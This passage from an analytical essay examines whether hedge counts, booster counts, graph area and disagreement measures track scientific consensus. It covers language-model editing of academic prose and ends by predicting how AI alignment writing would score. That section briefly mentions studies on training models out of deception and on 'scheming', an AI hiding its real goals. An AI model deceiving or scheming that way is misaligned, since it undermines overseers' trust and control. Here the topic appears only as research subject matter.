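Most of the fall came before 1990 in the hard fields and after 1990 in the soft ones. Boosters also became rarer in education and history, but in the other two fields they fell by only about 7 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

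Each discipline has only 20 articles per year. If those articles vary as much as Hu and Cao's did, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the difference between two years has a standard error of

4.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 1.4 hedges per 1,000 words

A 38 per cent fall from a rate of 12 would be 4.6, more than three times the standard error, so the overall decline is probably real. The timing is less certain, because samples this small are hardly enough to distinguish a 10 per cent fall from a 26 per cent fall. From a rate of 8, those falls would be 0.8 and 2.1. Yang and Guo's significance test makes the results look more certain than they are because it treats every word as a separate observation, although all the words in an article come from the same authors and reflect their habits.

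Yang and Guo conclude that the boundary between soft and hard disciplines has become more blurred, but their hedge figures don't really show this. Hedging rates fell by nearly the same proportion everywhere, so the ratio of soft-field to hard-field rates was about the same in 2020 as in 1960. The ratio was roughly 30 per cent higher in 1990, when hedging had already fallen in the hard fields but mostly not in the soft ones. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the year it is measured.

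Some of the changes are matters of fashion and don't show that physicists became more certain. In the 1960 physics articles, "about" was the usual word for giving an approximate number, and nobody used "around" for this. By 2020, "around" was the most common choice and "about" was the least common.

### The hard fields that didn't hedge less

An earlier survey found the decline only in soft fields. Hyland and Jiang (2016), in *Change of attitude?*, used 360 articles with about 2.2 million words, 30 from each of four disciplines in 1965, 1985 and 2015. These are their rates per 1,000 words:

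| Discipline | Hedges 1965 | Hedges 1985 | Hedges 2015 | Boosters 1965 | Boosters 1985 | Boosters 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied linguistics | 20.1 | 16.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Sociology | 18.8 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Electrical engineering | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Biology | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Hedging fell by 36 per cent in applied linguistics and 21 per cent in sociology, and rose by 14 per cent in biology and 8 per cent in electrical engineering. The rises were 1.8 hedges per 1,000 words in biology and 0.9 in electrical engineering, with a standard error of about 1.2, so both are uncertain. It seems safer to say that hedging didn't fall in these two fields.

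In 1965 the soft fields averaged 1.6 times as many hedges per 1,000 words as the hard fields, but in 2015 both groups averaged about 14. Applied linguistics by then had a lower hedge rate than biology, so a low rate is not a reliable sign that a field is hard. The convergence of the two groups may help explain the small gap that Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra found in articles from 2016 to 2020.

The rate of hedging in applied linguistics may have fallen partly because articles grew longer. The average article grew from about 3,700 words in 1965 to 7,900 in 2015, while the number of hedges in it rose only from about 74 to 102. Hyland and Jiang, in *In this paper we suggest*, also found that references to outside sources in these articles rose from 0.9 to 13.1 per 1,000 words. If passages that summarise earlier work contain fewer hedges than the rest of an article, adding more of these passages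 lowers the rate even when authors present their own findings as cautiously as before.

### A single topic and a single journal

*Epistemic stance and the construction of knowledge in science writing* (Poole, Gnann and Hahn-Powell, 2019) follows one research topic instead of whole disciplines. It covers 328 articles, published from 1972 to 2017, on chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards or away from chemicals. All of the articles cite the same 1972 paper. Over this period, hedges became less common and boosters became more common.

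This design comes closest to testing whether hedging falls as agreement grows, because the topic stayed much the same while knowledge about it accumulated. But it has no comparison topic, so the fall in hedges could be part of the wider decline that Yang and Guo found. A wider trend explains the rise in boosters less well, because boosters fell or barely changed in most other fields.

*Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) counted hedges in 2,652 articles that *Science* published between 1997 and 2021 and found that the rate fell. Thelwall reports that Yao, Wei and Wang used a program for the count and linked the decline to a more promotional style of science writing. However, *Science* publishes work from many fields. If its editors accepted fewer papers from fields with high hedge rates, the journal's average would fall even if no author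 wrote differently.

### Why the counts disagree

Yang and Guo's survey and Hyland and Jiang's both found that hedging declined in soft fields. Their results differ for hard fields, where hedging fell sharply in physics and mechanical engineering but not in biology or electrical engineering. The two surveys have no discipline in common, so they don't directly contradict each other.

Differences between journals probably explain much of this. Three of Hyland and Jiang's five biology journals were *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, *Biological Reviews* and *BioScience*, which mostly publish overviews of research. Someone who summarises an open debate has more reason to hedge than someone who reports an experiment on bacteria. Their engineering journals included two on control theory and one on information theory, where many articles contain proofs. The results for both fields are therefore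 weak evidence about laboratory science.

The choice of section also matters. Yang and Guo cite a study of applied linguistics abstracts in which hedging had increased in recent years, and a study of discussion sections in which it had declined. Abstracts and discussions have different purposes, so both results could be right.

Word lists probably explain more of the disagreement about boosters than about hedges. Yang and Guo count "highest" and "lowest" as boosters, and mechanical engineers used each about six times as often in 2020 as in 1960. But someone who reports the highest temperature in a table is describing a measurement, not necessarily expressing confidence. Boosters that express certainty, such as "show" and "must", fell by 15 per cent in mechanical engineering, about twice as much as boosters overall. For hedges, a different word list seems unlikely to turn a small rise into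 a 40 per cent fall.

### Imitation, promotion or agreement

Hyland and Jiang suggest that writers in the soft fields have been imitating the hard sciences. In applied linguistics and sociology, boosters such as "believe" and "think" gave way to more impersonal ones such as "show" and "demonstrate". Yang and Guo's dates also fit this explanation, since the hard fields changed first. But in the articles Hyland and Jiang studied, all of sociology's fall in hedging happened before 1985. Imitation also can't explain why physicists started to hedge less.

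Hyland and Jiang also mention a shift towards quantitative research. But in Hu and Cao's study, quantitative articles contained more hedges than qualitative ones, so this shift should have raised the rate of hedging. The explanation might still work if the teachers' personal accounts common in applied linguistics in 1965 contained more hedges than quantitative research does.

Self-promotion could explain a decline in hedging across fields, because researchers in every field compete for journal space, jobs and money. But researchers promoting their results should also use more boosters, and boosters fell in three of Hyland and Jiang's four disciplines. Perhaps researchers now promote their work with words such as "novel", which most lists of boosters omit. Hyland and Jiang also use competition to explain why scientists have become more visible in their articles, especially by writing "we".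 If competition can explain both more and less commentary from authors, almost any result would be consistent with it.

Hedges would be a useful measure of hardness if they declined because researchers came to agree more, but that explanation doesn't seem to fit every field. It is plausible for physics, where researchers put together the Standard Model of particle physics in the 1960s and 1970s, and where certainty scores also recovered after about 1960. But mechanical engineers also cut their hedges by a third over the same years, without any comparable theory. Historians cut theirs almost as much, and it seems even less likely that they came to agree with one another almost as much as physicists did.

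Convention therefore seems the best explanation for most of the shared decline, much as changing standards explain why mathematicians gave up diagrams and later took them up again. Agreement may also have contributed in chemotaxis. Some of the decline may be unrelated to research, since English speakers in general may use "may" and "would" less than they did in 1960. Counting these words in newspapers from the same years would help show how much of the decline this explains.

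Geology offers a better test, because most geologists rejected continental drift in the 1950s and accepted plate tectonics by the early 1970s. Researchers could compare papers on moving continents with papers on an undisputed topic, such as mineral chemistry, from the same journals:

effect of agreement ≈ (change in hedge rate, disputed topic) − (change in hedge rate, undisputed topic)

If the rate fell by 5 in the papers on continents (from 14 to 9) and by 2 in the papers on minerals (from 11 to 9), subtracting the second fall from the first would leave a fall of 3 that agreement could explain. The subtraction would remove the effect of any habit that changed equally in both groups.

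### Writing with the help of language models

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, changes in hedging may also come from the software that authors use. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared abstracts from before and after the release at four machine-learning conferences, using 44,946 papers from 2020 to 2025. The frequency of ten common hedges fell by 23 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while words such as "demonstrate", "achieve" and "prove" stayed level at about 9.3. With an average abstract length of 177 words, hedges fell from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four.

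Jang and colleagues think language models probably removed the hedges, because assertive words should have become more common at the same time if researchers' own habits had changed. That argument is weak, because hedging in physics fell by 40 per cent between 1960 and 2020, mostly before 1990, while the use of assertive words hardly changed.

They also cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5 per cent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to these conferences and the other abstracts hedged as much as before, language models could account for the whole decline only if the modified abstracts contained no hedges at all. The share at machine-learning conferences may well be higher, but other causes probably contributed.

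A simple comparison of before and after also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from a decline that was already happening. One solution is to ask whether the trend itself changed:

rate = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D* + *d*·*D*·(*t* − *T*)

Here *t* is the date, *T* is the release date, and *D* is 0 before the release and 1 after it. *b* is the trend before the release, *c* is any sudden jump, and *d* is the change in the trend. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) takes this general approach with more than 600,000 abstracts, and reports that the abstracts increasingly use longer words and score as less readable. The paper warns that translation tools and new editing habits may also have contributed. Applying the same method to hedges would be a fairer test than comparing two averages.

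Another solution is to have models rewrite old papers, so that the wording changes but the research doesn't. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the models added qualifications that the original didn't support. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, the newer OpenAI models added many. In paragraphs that analysed results, the originals and GPT-4o's versions both had 0.4 sentences with such a qualification per 1,000 words. GPT-5.5's versions had 4.7 and GPT-6-astra's had 13, while those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.8.

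If each qualification GPT-6-astra added contained one hedge, the additions would more than double the hedge rate of a typical physics article in Hyland's table. This is compatible with the decline Jang and colleagues found, because most of their papers date from when authors had older models, and many authors probably asked only for polishing. The effect of AI assistance therefore depends on the model and the request, and a field's hedge rate could fall for two years and then rise after a software update.

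Some of GPT-6-astra's extra caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked a sample of rewrites against the full papers, this time from a prompt that asked the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students judged that 18 of GPT-6-astra's changes retracted a claim, and they agreed that 13 of these retractions were warranted. But of 60 qualifications added by three models, both considered 36 redundant. In one unnecessary change, the model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", although the paper's results supported the original claim. This sentence contains none of the ten hedges that Jang and colleagues count, and "establish" is on their list of assertive words, so a program that didn't check the context would count the weakened claim as a sign of confidence.

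AI reviewers may encourage hedging. Liao and colleagues had two models score rewritten paragraphs from 1 to 10, and the average score fell by 0.82 when another model deleted only the qualifications. In a small test, four human readers found GPT-6-astra's cautious versions harder to read than its polished ones. If conferences rely on AI reviewers, authors in every field could learn to hedge more, regardless of how strong they think their evidence is.

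People also edit what models write. In clinical notes, a very different genre, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians removed 6,990 hedges from the passages they reworded and added 10,381. But those passages became about 43 per cent longer, so the number of hedges per word hardly changed. The most common substitution replaced "likely" with "possibly", which makes a statement less certain without changing the number of hedges.

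AI use also varies between fields. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) compared 823,798 abstracts and found the largest changes in style in computer science and the smallest in mathematics. Jang and colleagues cite estimates that models revise 22.5 per cent of the text in computer science abstracts and 7.7 per cent in mathematics abstracts. Suppose two fields with the same hedging habits had these rates of revision. If revision doubled the hedge rate, the first field would have 1.14 times as many hedges as the second, roughly equal to the whole gap between soft and hard fields in Smirnova and Pérez-Guerra's count. If revision instead cut hedges by a fifth, the two fields would differ by only about 3 per cent.

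Language models may also make old word lists less suitable. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that papers in language processing now tend to use more complex words, such as "enhance" instead of "improve". Authors may be replacing familiar hedges in the same way, and a list drawn from older articles would miss the replacements.

Comparisons between fields are therefore safest when they use articles published before November 2022. If a field has published most of its work since then, its hedge rate is best compared with the rates of other fields in the same year, preferably fields whose authors use language models about as much.

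## Checking the markers against each other and against disagreement

If graphs and cautious wording both reflect how hard a field is, they should put fields in roughly the same order. They agree about physics and sociology, but not about biology or mathematics:

| Field | Graph area | Hedges per 1,000 words | Certainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | about 17% | 9.6 | high |
| Mathematics | low | – | high |
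| Biology | about 17% (8.5% in the 2021 survey) | 13.6 | lowest of ten fields |
| Psychology | 10.4% in the 2021 survey | – | low |
| Sociology | low | 14.7 | low |

The figures of about 17 per cent are Best's rough level for biology and physics. The hedge rates come from Hyland and the certainty scores from Shao and Sourati. Hyland didn't study psychology or mathematics, and hedge rates based on other word lists wouldn't be comparable with Hyland's.

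Biology looks about as hard as physics by its graphs, but its hedge rate is close to that of sociology and its abstracts sound the least certain of all. Mathematics looks soft by its graphs but hard by its language. Ranking the five fields by graph area and by certainty, counting fields the table can't separate as ties, gives a correlation of about −0.25. Adding chemistry and economics, on which the two markers agree, raises it to about 0.1. Then leaving out mathematics, since graph area only works for fields that collect data, raises it to 0.3. Seven fields are too few to rule out a real relation, but two good measures of the same thing should correlate more strongly than this.

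The two markers probably reflect different features of research. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* quotes the explanation that results in physics, and to a slightly lesser extent biology, are easy to plot because they are so clean and the effects are so large. That would explain why biologists print many graphs even though they hedge their explanations. Mathematicians have no measurements to plot, and they have little to hedge because they prove their results.

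Clean results might also help researchers agree, in which case graphs would be a sign of agreement without causing it. To find out whether either marker varies with agreement, we need a separate measure of how much researchers disagree.

### Counting stated disagreements

In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) looked for disagreement in sentences that cite other work. They used the full text of about 3.9 million articles published by Elsevier from 2000 to 2015, which contained 118 million such sentences.

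They counted two kinds of disagreement. In one, a paper at least partly contradicts a paper it cites, for example by reporting that coffee doesn't cause cancer when the earlier study reported that it does. In the other, the author reports a controversy in the literature without taking a side. Hedging is different, because someone who writes that coffee "may" cause cancer hasn't said that anyone is wrong.

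The researchers started with 13 groups of signal terms, such as "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus". They searched for each group alone and near words from each of four other sets, which referred to studies, ideas, methods or results, for a total of 65 searches. They drew 50 sentences from nearly every search, and two team members independently judged whether each sentence really reported a disagreement. The judges saw only the sentence, not the name of the field, though the topic was often obvious. They agreed 85.5 per cent of the time.

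The team kept the 23 searches for which both judges accepted at least 80 per cent of the sentences. "Contrast" on its own reached only 20 per cent, because authors also use it for differences that nobody disputes, but it passed when a word such as "theory" or "hypothesis" appeared within four words of it.

| Broad field | Share of citing sentences that report disagreement | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
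| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 160 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% | 240 |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% | 340 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% | 670 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% | 1,700 |

Lowering the cutoff to 70 per cent added 13 searches but left the fields in the same order. Authors were also 2.4 times as likely to report disagreement when citing other people's work as when citing their own, as we would expect if the searches find real disagreement.

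The order of fields by disagreement fits the certainty scores better than it fits graph area. Mathematics is at the hard end, and biomedicine is closer to the social sciences than to physics. However, the fit is imperfect because biologists sound less certain than sociologists but seem to disagree less.

Stated disagreement and hedging also changed differently over time. From 2000 to 2015, the rate of disagreement fell by 35 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering, and by 5 per cent in the social sciences and humanities. In Yang and Guo's counts for 1990 to 2020, hedging fell by about 10 per cent in physics and mechanical engineering, but by more than 25 per cent in history and education. If hedging mainly reflected disagreement, it should have fallen most in physics and engineering. This comparison is rough, because Yang and Guo used small samples and covered a longer period.

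### Habits of open criticism

Lamers and colleagues' measure also depends on what authors choose to write. The team mentions "agonism", a custom in many humanities fields of presenting an argument as an attack on earlier ones. A philosopher who follows this custom will report disagreements that a chemist with the same doubts might leave out.

The searches depend on each field's vocabulary, too. Two ways of measuring how fast the universe is expanding give different answers, and cosmologists call this conflict the Hubble tension. "Tension" isn't among the signal terms, so the searches will miss a sentence that uses only that word for the disagreement. They also produce false hits in political science, where researchers study debates and conflicts.

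False hits probably can't explain the whole gap between fields. If every hit in the physical sciences was right and 40 per cent of those in the social sciences and humanities were wrong, the ratio between them would fall from about 4 to 2.4. About three-quarters would have to be wrong to remove the gap. Missed disagreements are harder to estimate because nobody checked how many there were in each field.

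The type of article also affects the count. About a quarter of review articles contained at least one of these sentences, compared with 3.5 per cent of all publications. A field that publishes many reviews will therefore seem to have more disagreement, even if its researchers disagree no more than those in other fields.

The differences within broad fields are harder to explain by custom alone. When Lamers and colleagues divided the literature into 817 smaller fields, health policy had more disagreement than most of medicine, and transport research had the most in mathematics and computer science. Disagreement was also high in fields that study the distant geological past, where researchers cannot repeat the events they study. This suggests that subject matter affects how much researchers disagree. Custom could still explain part of the difference, since health policy researchers may have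 learned to write from social scientists.

Small fields can also score high because of one argument. Many of the papers that drew the most disagreement were about the origin of a single geological structure, the North China Craton.

### Measuring shared vocabulary

Evans and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on authors mentioning a disagreement. They reasoned that researchers who share theories and methods will keep using the same words, while rival schools will each have their own. They took about 168,000 titles and abstracts from eight disciplines, published from 1991 to 2011, and calculated:

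consensus score = 1 − *H* / log *V*, where *H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ)

Here *V* is the number of different words in a discipline's texts, and each *p* is one word's share of the text. *H* is the entropy, which is highest when all words are equally common. In a language of four words, each making up 25 per cent of the text, the score is 0. If one word makes up 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, the score is about 0.32.

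The natural sciences generally scored higher than the social sciences. Within the social sciences, economics and psychology scored higher than sociology and political science. Mathematics ranked among the hard fields, as it did in the count of disagreements.

Part of the gap may come from sample size. For 2009 to 2011, the physics sample had 983,417 words, 27,119 of them distinct, while the sociology sample had 58,416 words, 5,947 of them distinct. Larger samples tend to score higher even when people write in the same way. If the second most common word in both fields were half as frequent as the most common one, the third a third as frequent, and so on, physics would still score about 0.02 higher with vocabularies of these sizes. The disciplines' scores span roughly 0.1, so sample size could account for about a fifth of the range. Taking the same number of words from each discipline would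 remove the problem.

A bigger concern is that researchers who disagree can use the same words. A physicist who thinks string theory is the best hope for a theory of gravity and one who thinks it's a dead end will both write "string theory" many times. Concentrated vocabulary shows that researchers are discussing the same things, which may be necessary for consensus but isn't sufficient.

### The case for consensus

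The best argument that the markers reflect consensus is that many different measures put the physical and social sciences at opposite ends. In *Psychology's status as a scientific discipline*, Simonton (2004) combined seven measures of scientific status, including graph use and how far researchers agree when they evaluate one another. The seven measures were consistent with one another, which gives some reason to think that graph use and agreement go together, at least across the five disciplines Simonton ranked.

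Fanelli and Glänzel add evidence that doesn't depend on wording. They looked for shared references among papers published at almost the same time, so that the authors couldn't have taken references from one another. Papers in the physical sciences tended to share several references with a few other papers, while papers in the social sciences tended to share fewer references with many. Fanelli and Glänzel argue that this pattern is unlikely to be just a habit of style, because no single author controls it. They accept that culture shapes how researchers write, but think the subject matter limits which habits can develop.

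The argument is good evidence against the view that all these differences are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of agreement within a field, because rivals who work on the same problem also cite the same papers. A measure could also separate physics from sociology without being related to consensus. The measures aren't independent, and researchers often chose them because they expected them to work. Ten of them all putting physics on the hard side is therefore not the 1-in-1,024 coincidence it would be if they were independent and each had an even chance of doing so. Biology and mathematics are better tests, and for those fields graph use and hedging language give conflicting results.

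### The case for convention

The best counterargument is Cole's finding that agreement on new research hardly differs between fields. The evidence came partly from how reviewers judged applications to the US National Science Foundation. If the finding is right, a marker that follows rated hardness almost perfectly can't also be following agreement on new research.

We can work out how strong this argument is. Let *r* be the correlation between graph area and rated hardness, and *s* the correlation between agreement on current research and rated hardness. The correlation between graph area and agreement must then lie in the range

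*rs* ± √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²))

Smith and colleagues found a correlation of *r* = 0.97 between graph use and hardness. If agreement has no relation to hardness, their correlation *s* is 0, and the correlation between graph use and agreement can't be above 0.24. If *s* is 0.3, it could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.52. So even if Cole's finding is only modestly wrong, graph use and agreement could be moderately correlated. If the true value of *r* is 0.80, the low end of its confidence interval, the limit rises from 0.24 to 0.60 even when *s* is 0.

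Cole's finding has weaknesses. Fanelli and Glänzel note that a later review combined Cole's results with others and did find a hierarchy. They also criticize most studies of this kind for comparing only a few fields and using small samples.

Agreement between reviewers is also hard to compare across fields, because it depends on how much the applications differ in quality. Suppose each score is the application's real quality plus the reviewer's personal taste. The correlation between two reviewers' scores is then

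variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance in taste)

If both variances are 1 in physics and 2 in sociology, the correlation is 0.5 in both fields. The two fields could therefore look equally divided even though sociologists' tastes differ more.

A recent survey shows that physicists disagree a lot about some of their biggest open questions. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. The only answer with more than two-thirds support was that the Big Bang refers to a hot, dense early state and not necessarily to the beginning of time. The most popular interpretation of quantum mechanics got 36 per cent. String theory was the most popular approach to quantum gravity, with 19 per cent, according to the University of Waterloo's *Largest-ever survey of physicists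 puts Standard Model of cosmology under scrutiny*.

This supports only half of Cole's claim, because nobody asked sociologists comparable questions. The survey was also open to anyone who wanted to answer, and it asked about topics known to be controversial. Most physicists don't work on black holes or the origin of the universe, and someone who measures the conductivity of a new alloy may have little to disagree about.

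Graph area seems unlikely to measure agreement on new results. It could still reflect agreement on methods and measurement, which cosmologists share even when they disagree about what dark energy is. Astronomy offers an easy way to test this. Lamers and colleagues found more disagreement in fields related to astronomy than in most of the physical sciences. Astronomers should therefore give less space to graphs than other physicists do if graph area reflects agreement on findings, and about as much if it reflects agreement on methods and measurement.

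### A study that could decide

Following one field before and after its researchers settled a dispute would be a better test than comparing more fields. The comparison of continental drift with mineral chemistry is one version of this, but it covers only hedges and takes the date of agreement from history books. A fuller version would measure agreement separately and track graphs, hedges and certainty scores together.

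Stomach ulcers would be a good case. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stress and acid, but in 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Researchers could collect papers on the cause of ulcers from before and after the change, along with papers from the same journals on a condition whose cause was not in dispute. Readers who saw only a plain summary of each paper's conclusion would record whether it supported the bacterial explanation. If a share *p* of the papers supported it and the rest opposed it, the chance that two randomly chosen papers disagreed would be

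disagreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.5 when the papers are evenly split and about 0.1 when 95 per cent are on one side. Citations would provide a second check. Evans and colleagues describe work by Shwed and Bearman, who used citation networks to follow how researchers reached consensus in particular debates. If the papers stopped dividing into separate camps at about the time *p* approached 1, we could be fairly confident about the date of agreement.

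If the markers follow agreement, hedging should fall more in the ulcer papers than in the comparison papers, and certainty and graph area should rise more. If they follow convention, both groups should change by about the same amount. The markers could also differ from each other. If hedging fell while graph area stayed the same, for instance, that would suggest that graphs depend more on the data than on agreement.

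The researchers would have to compare similar kinds of study. Once doctors accepted the bacterial explanation, many moved from looking for causes to testing drugs, and drug trials have their own writing style and standard graphs. The researchers should therefore compare a trial from 1998 with one from 1982.

The study wouldn't need to be very large. If hedge rates vary between articles with a standard deviation of about 4.5, as in Hu and Cao's study, 100 papers in each of the four groups would give a standard error of

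4.5 × √(4/100) = 0.9 hedges per 1,000 words

A difference of 3 would then be easy to see. But one dispute could be a special case, so the researchers would need to repeat the study on several.

Some of these should be cases where agreement broke down. Hedging has been falling in many fields, so a rise after a new dispute begins is easier to distinguish from the general trend than a fall after a dispute ends. Dark energy might be such a case. At a conference in 2024, 38 per cent of 85 scientists favoured a cosmological constant, in which dark energy never changes, and 16 per cent favoured a form that varies over time. In the 2025 survey, after new observations hinted at variation, the figures were 24 and 26 per cent. Some of the change may be due to differences in who answered. The comparison papers should come from other areas of astronomy in the same years, since many authors were using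 language models by then.

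## How writing on AI alignment would score

Nobody seems to have published a count of hedges in writing on AI alignment, and the graph surveys by Cleveland, Smith's group and Riedel's group didn't cover the field, so we can only predict its scores. This is difficult because alignment researchers publish at least four kinds of text. Experimental papers follow the conventions of machine learning, theoretical papers follow those of mathematics, and company reports and forum essays each have their own.

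### Graphs and hedges in four kinds of text

Experimental papers probably have a lot of graphs. Machine learning conferences usually limit the main text to eight to ten pages, and authors use much of that space to plot how models scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Eight of the nine figures in its main text are plots. If each plot took up a quarter of a page in a ten-page paper, the fractional graph area would be 0.20, above Best's rough level for physics.

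The result would depend on whether figures in the appendix count. This paper has at least 32 figures, so most of them are outside the main text.

The plots also cover only what the researchers could measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and they acknowledge that benchmark scores are only proxies for how a model would behave in use. Two researchers could accept every plot and still disagree about whether the work made progress toward aligned AI.

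Experimental alignment papers would plausibly have 10 to 14 hedges per 1,000 words. Physics and engineering had 8 to 10 in Hyland's table, and Hu and Cao's quantitative social science articles had 11.6. Alignment papers may be at the higher end because they often discuss AI systems that don't exist yet. For example, the introduction to Chen and colleagues' paper begins by predicting that AI agents "will likely" become superhuman at various tasks and that leading companies "may eventually" let them automate alignment research. Both hedges express uncertainty about the future of AI rather than about the paper's experiments.

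Peer review could lower the rate of hedging. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports an experiment in which three language models reviewed 504 machine learning papers. All three gave confidently worded versions of the papers lower scores after the researchers added hedges. The AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' study rewarded qualifications, which can be written without any of the listed hedges. Authors who want to please such reviewers might therefore keep their caveats but remove words like "may".

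Theoretical papers probably have fewer hedges, perhaps 5 to 9 per 1,000 words. In Thelwall's study, hedges were less universal in two of the eight journals, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, possibly because formal mathematics doesn't need them. A program would also count some words that aren't hedges, such as the "suppose" that sets a condition in a lemma of *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a machine learning theory paper.

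Alignment theorists are likely to print more graphs than pure mathematicians, because they can test their equations by training models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = Cov(reproductive success, trait) / average reproductive success

In training, actions that earn more reward are like organisms that leave more offspring. The paper starts with a toy system whose reward depends on a hidden quality. A separate trait correlates with that quality but doesn't affect the reward. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and rarer when it is negative, and the curve reconstructed from the equation overlaps the observed one. A paper like this could combine the low hedge rate of mathematics with some of the plots of an experimental paper.

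Company reports are harder to predict, because a company has reasons both to hedge and to sound confident. Promising that a model is safe could lead to a lawsuit, but customers want reassurance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which announces a study, hedges mostly about the future. It also phrases doubts as questions, such as whether language models could help align themselves. Formal safety reports may be more cautious than announcements, and tend to mix charts with long tables and descriptions.

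Forum essays should have the most hedges and the fewest graphs. Many alignment researchers post on LessWrong, where authors commonly state how confident they are, sometimes by writing "I think". Hyland and Jiang count that phrase as a booster. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) reprints a 2016 essay by Paul Christiano about aligning AI built with methods much like those already known. The essay's first paragraph uses "I think" twice in 73 words, both times to mark a claim as Christiano's opinion. A standard program would count both as signs of extra certainty.

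Forum authors also express doubt in numbers. A hedge list would miss a statement that a plan has a 30 per cent chance of working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. One estimate is 7.2 hours, with an interval that runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit, so it is very uncertain even though it contains no hedges.

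Labels can also make a text look less hedged than it is. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy mathematical model, puts "Hypothesis" or "Opinion" in front of some claims and then words them without hedges. One of these opinions is that studying the "physics of RL dynamics" is how to reach a hard "science of scheming". RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and scheming is when an AI system hides its real goals. So at least one author wants the field to become a harder science and takes physics as the model. If others do too, they may adopt the graphs and equations of physics before they agree with each other as much as physicists do.

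Graph area isn't well defined for a forum essay, because the text gets longer on a narrow screen and the plots may shrink. Anyone measuring it would have to print every essay at the same page width and font size.

These predictions are guesses based on the habits each kind of text has inherited:

| Kind of text | Graph area | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental papers | 10–20% | 10–14 |
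| Theoretical papers | 2–8% | 5–9 |
| Company reports | 4–12% | 10–16 |
| Forum essays | 0–4% | 15–25 |

### A count on three short passages

A small count across three passages shows how the method works on alignment writing. The first passage, which is experimental, is the abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper. The second is the first four sentences of Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which summarises a mathematical paper by van der Weij and colleagues about why some traits become more common in training. The third is the summary and three numbered premises that open Betley's essay *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), which argues for a better vocabulary for describing what language models do.

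The count includes words that weaken a claim, but not "can" when it refers to an ability. Each hyphenated word counts as one word, and headings don't count.

| Passage | Words | Hedges found | Total | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental abstract | 164 | may (3), suggest, suggesting, largely | 6 | 37 |
| Summary of the mathematical paper | 76 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Forum essay | 81 | could (2), seems (2), likely (2), might, often | 8 | 99 |

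This comparison is an illustration and gives almost no evidence about alignment writing as a whole. The forum essay has the highest hedging rate and the mathematical summary the lowest, as predicted, but the experimental abstract has about three times the predicted rate. Four of its six hedges are in the last two sentences, which cover what the results suggest. The other 124 words contain two hedges, a rate of 16 per 1,000.

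Other parts of the same paper give very different results. The first two paragraphs on how the evaluation works have 114 words and no hedges. The paragraph on limitations has 129 words and uses "may" four times, a rate of 31 per 1,000 words. The score could therefore depend more on the choice of passage than on the field.

The mathematical summary has no hedges partly because it makes few claims that would need one. It opens with a question, and another sentence only announces what the paper introduces. It also contains no equations, so it can't show how the paper presents its results. Even at a rate of 18 hedges per 1,000 words, a 76-word passage like this one would have 1.37 hedges on average, and about a quarter of such passages would have none (*e*^(−1.37) ≈ 0.25).

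The word list changes the results too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list that includes "may", "could", "seem" and "likely" but not "suggest", "largely" or "often". With that list, the abstract's rate falls by half, to 18, while the essay's falls only from 99 to 86. Counting "seems likely" as one hedge instead of two would also be reasonable, and would lower the essay's rate on the original list to 74.

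### How much text a real count would need

Suppose one text really has 10 hedges per 1,000 words and another has 18, close to Hyland's averages for hard and soft fields. If hedges fell independently at a constant rate, the number of words needed from each text would be

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates per word. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.010 and 0.018, *N* is 7.84 × 0.028 / 0.000064, or about 3,400 words. The expected counts would be 34 and 62.

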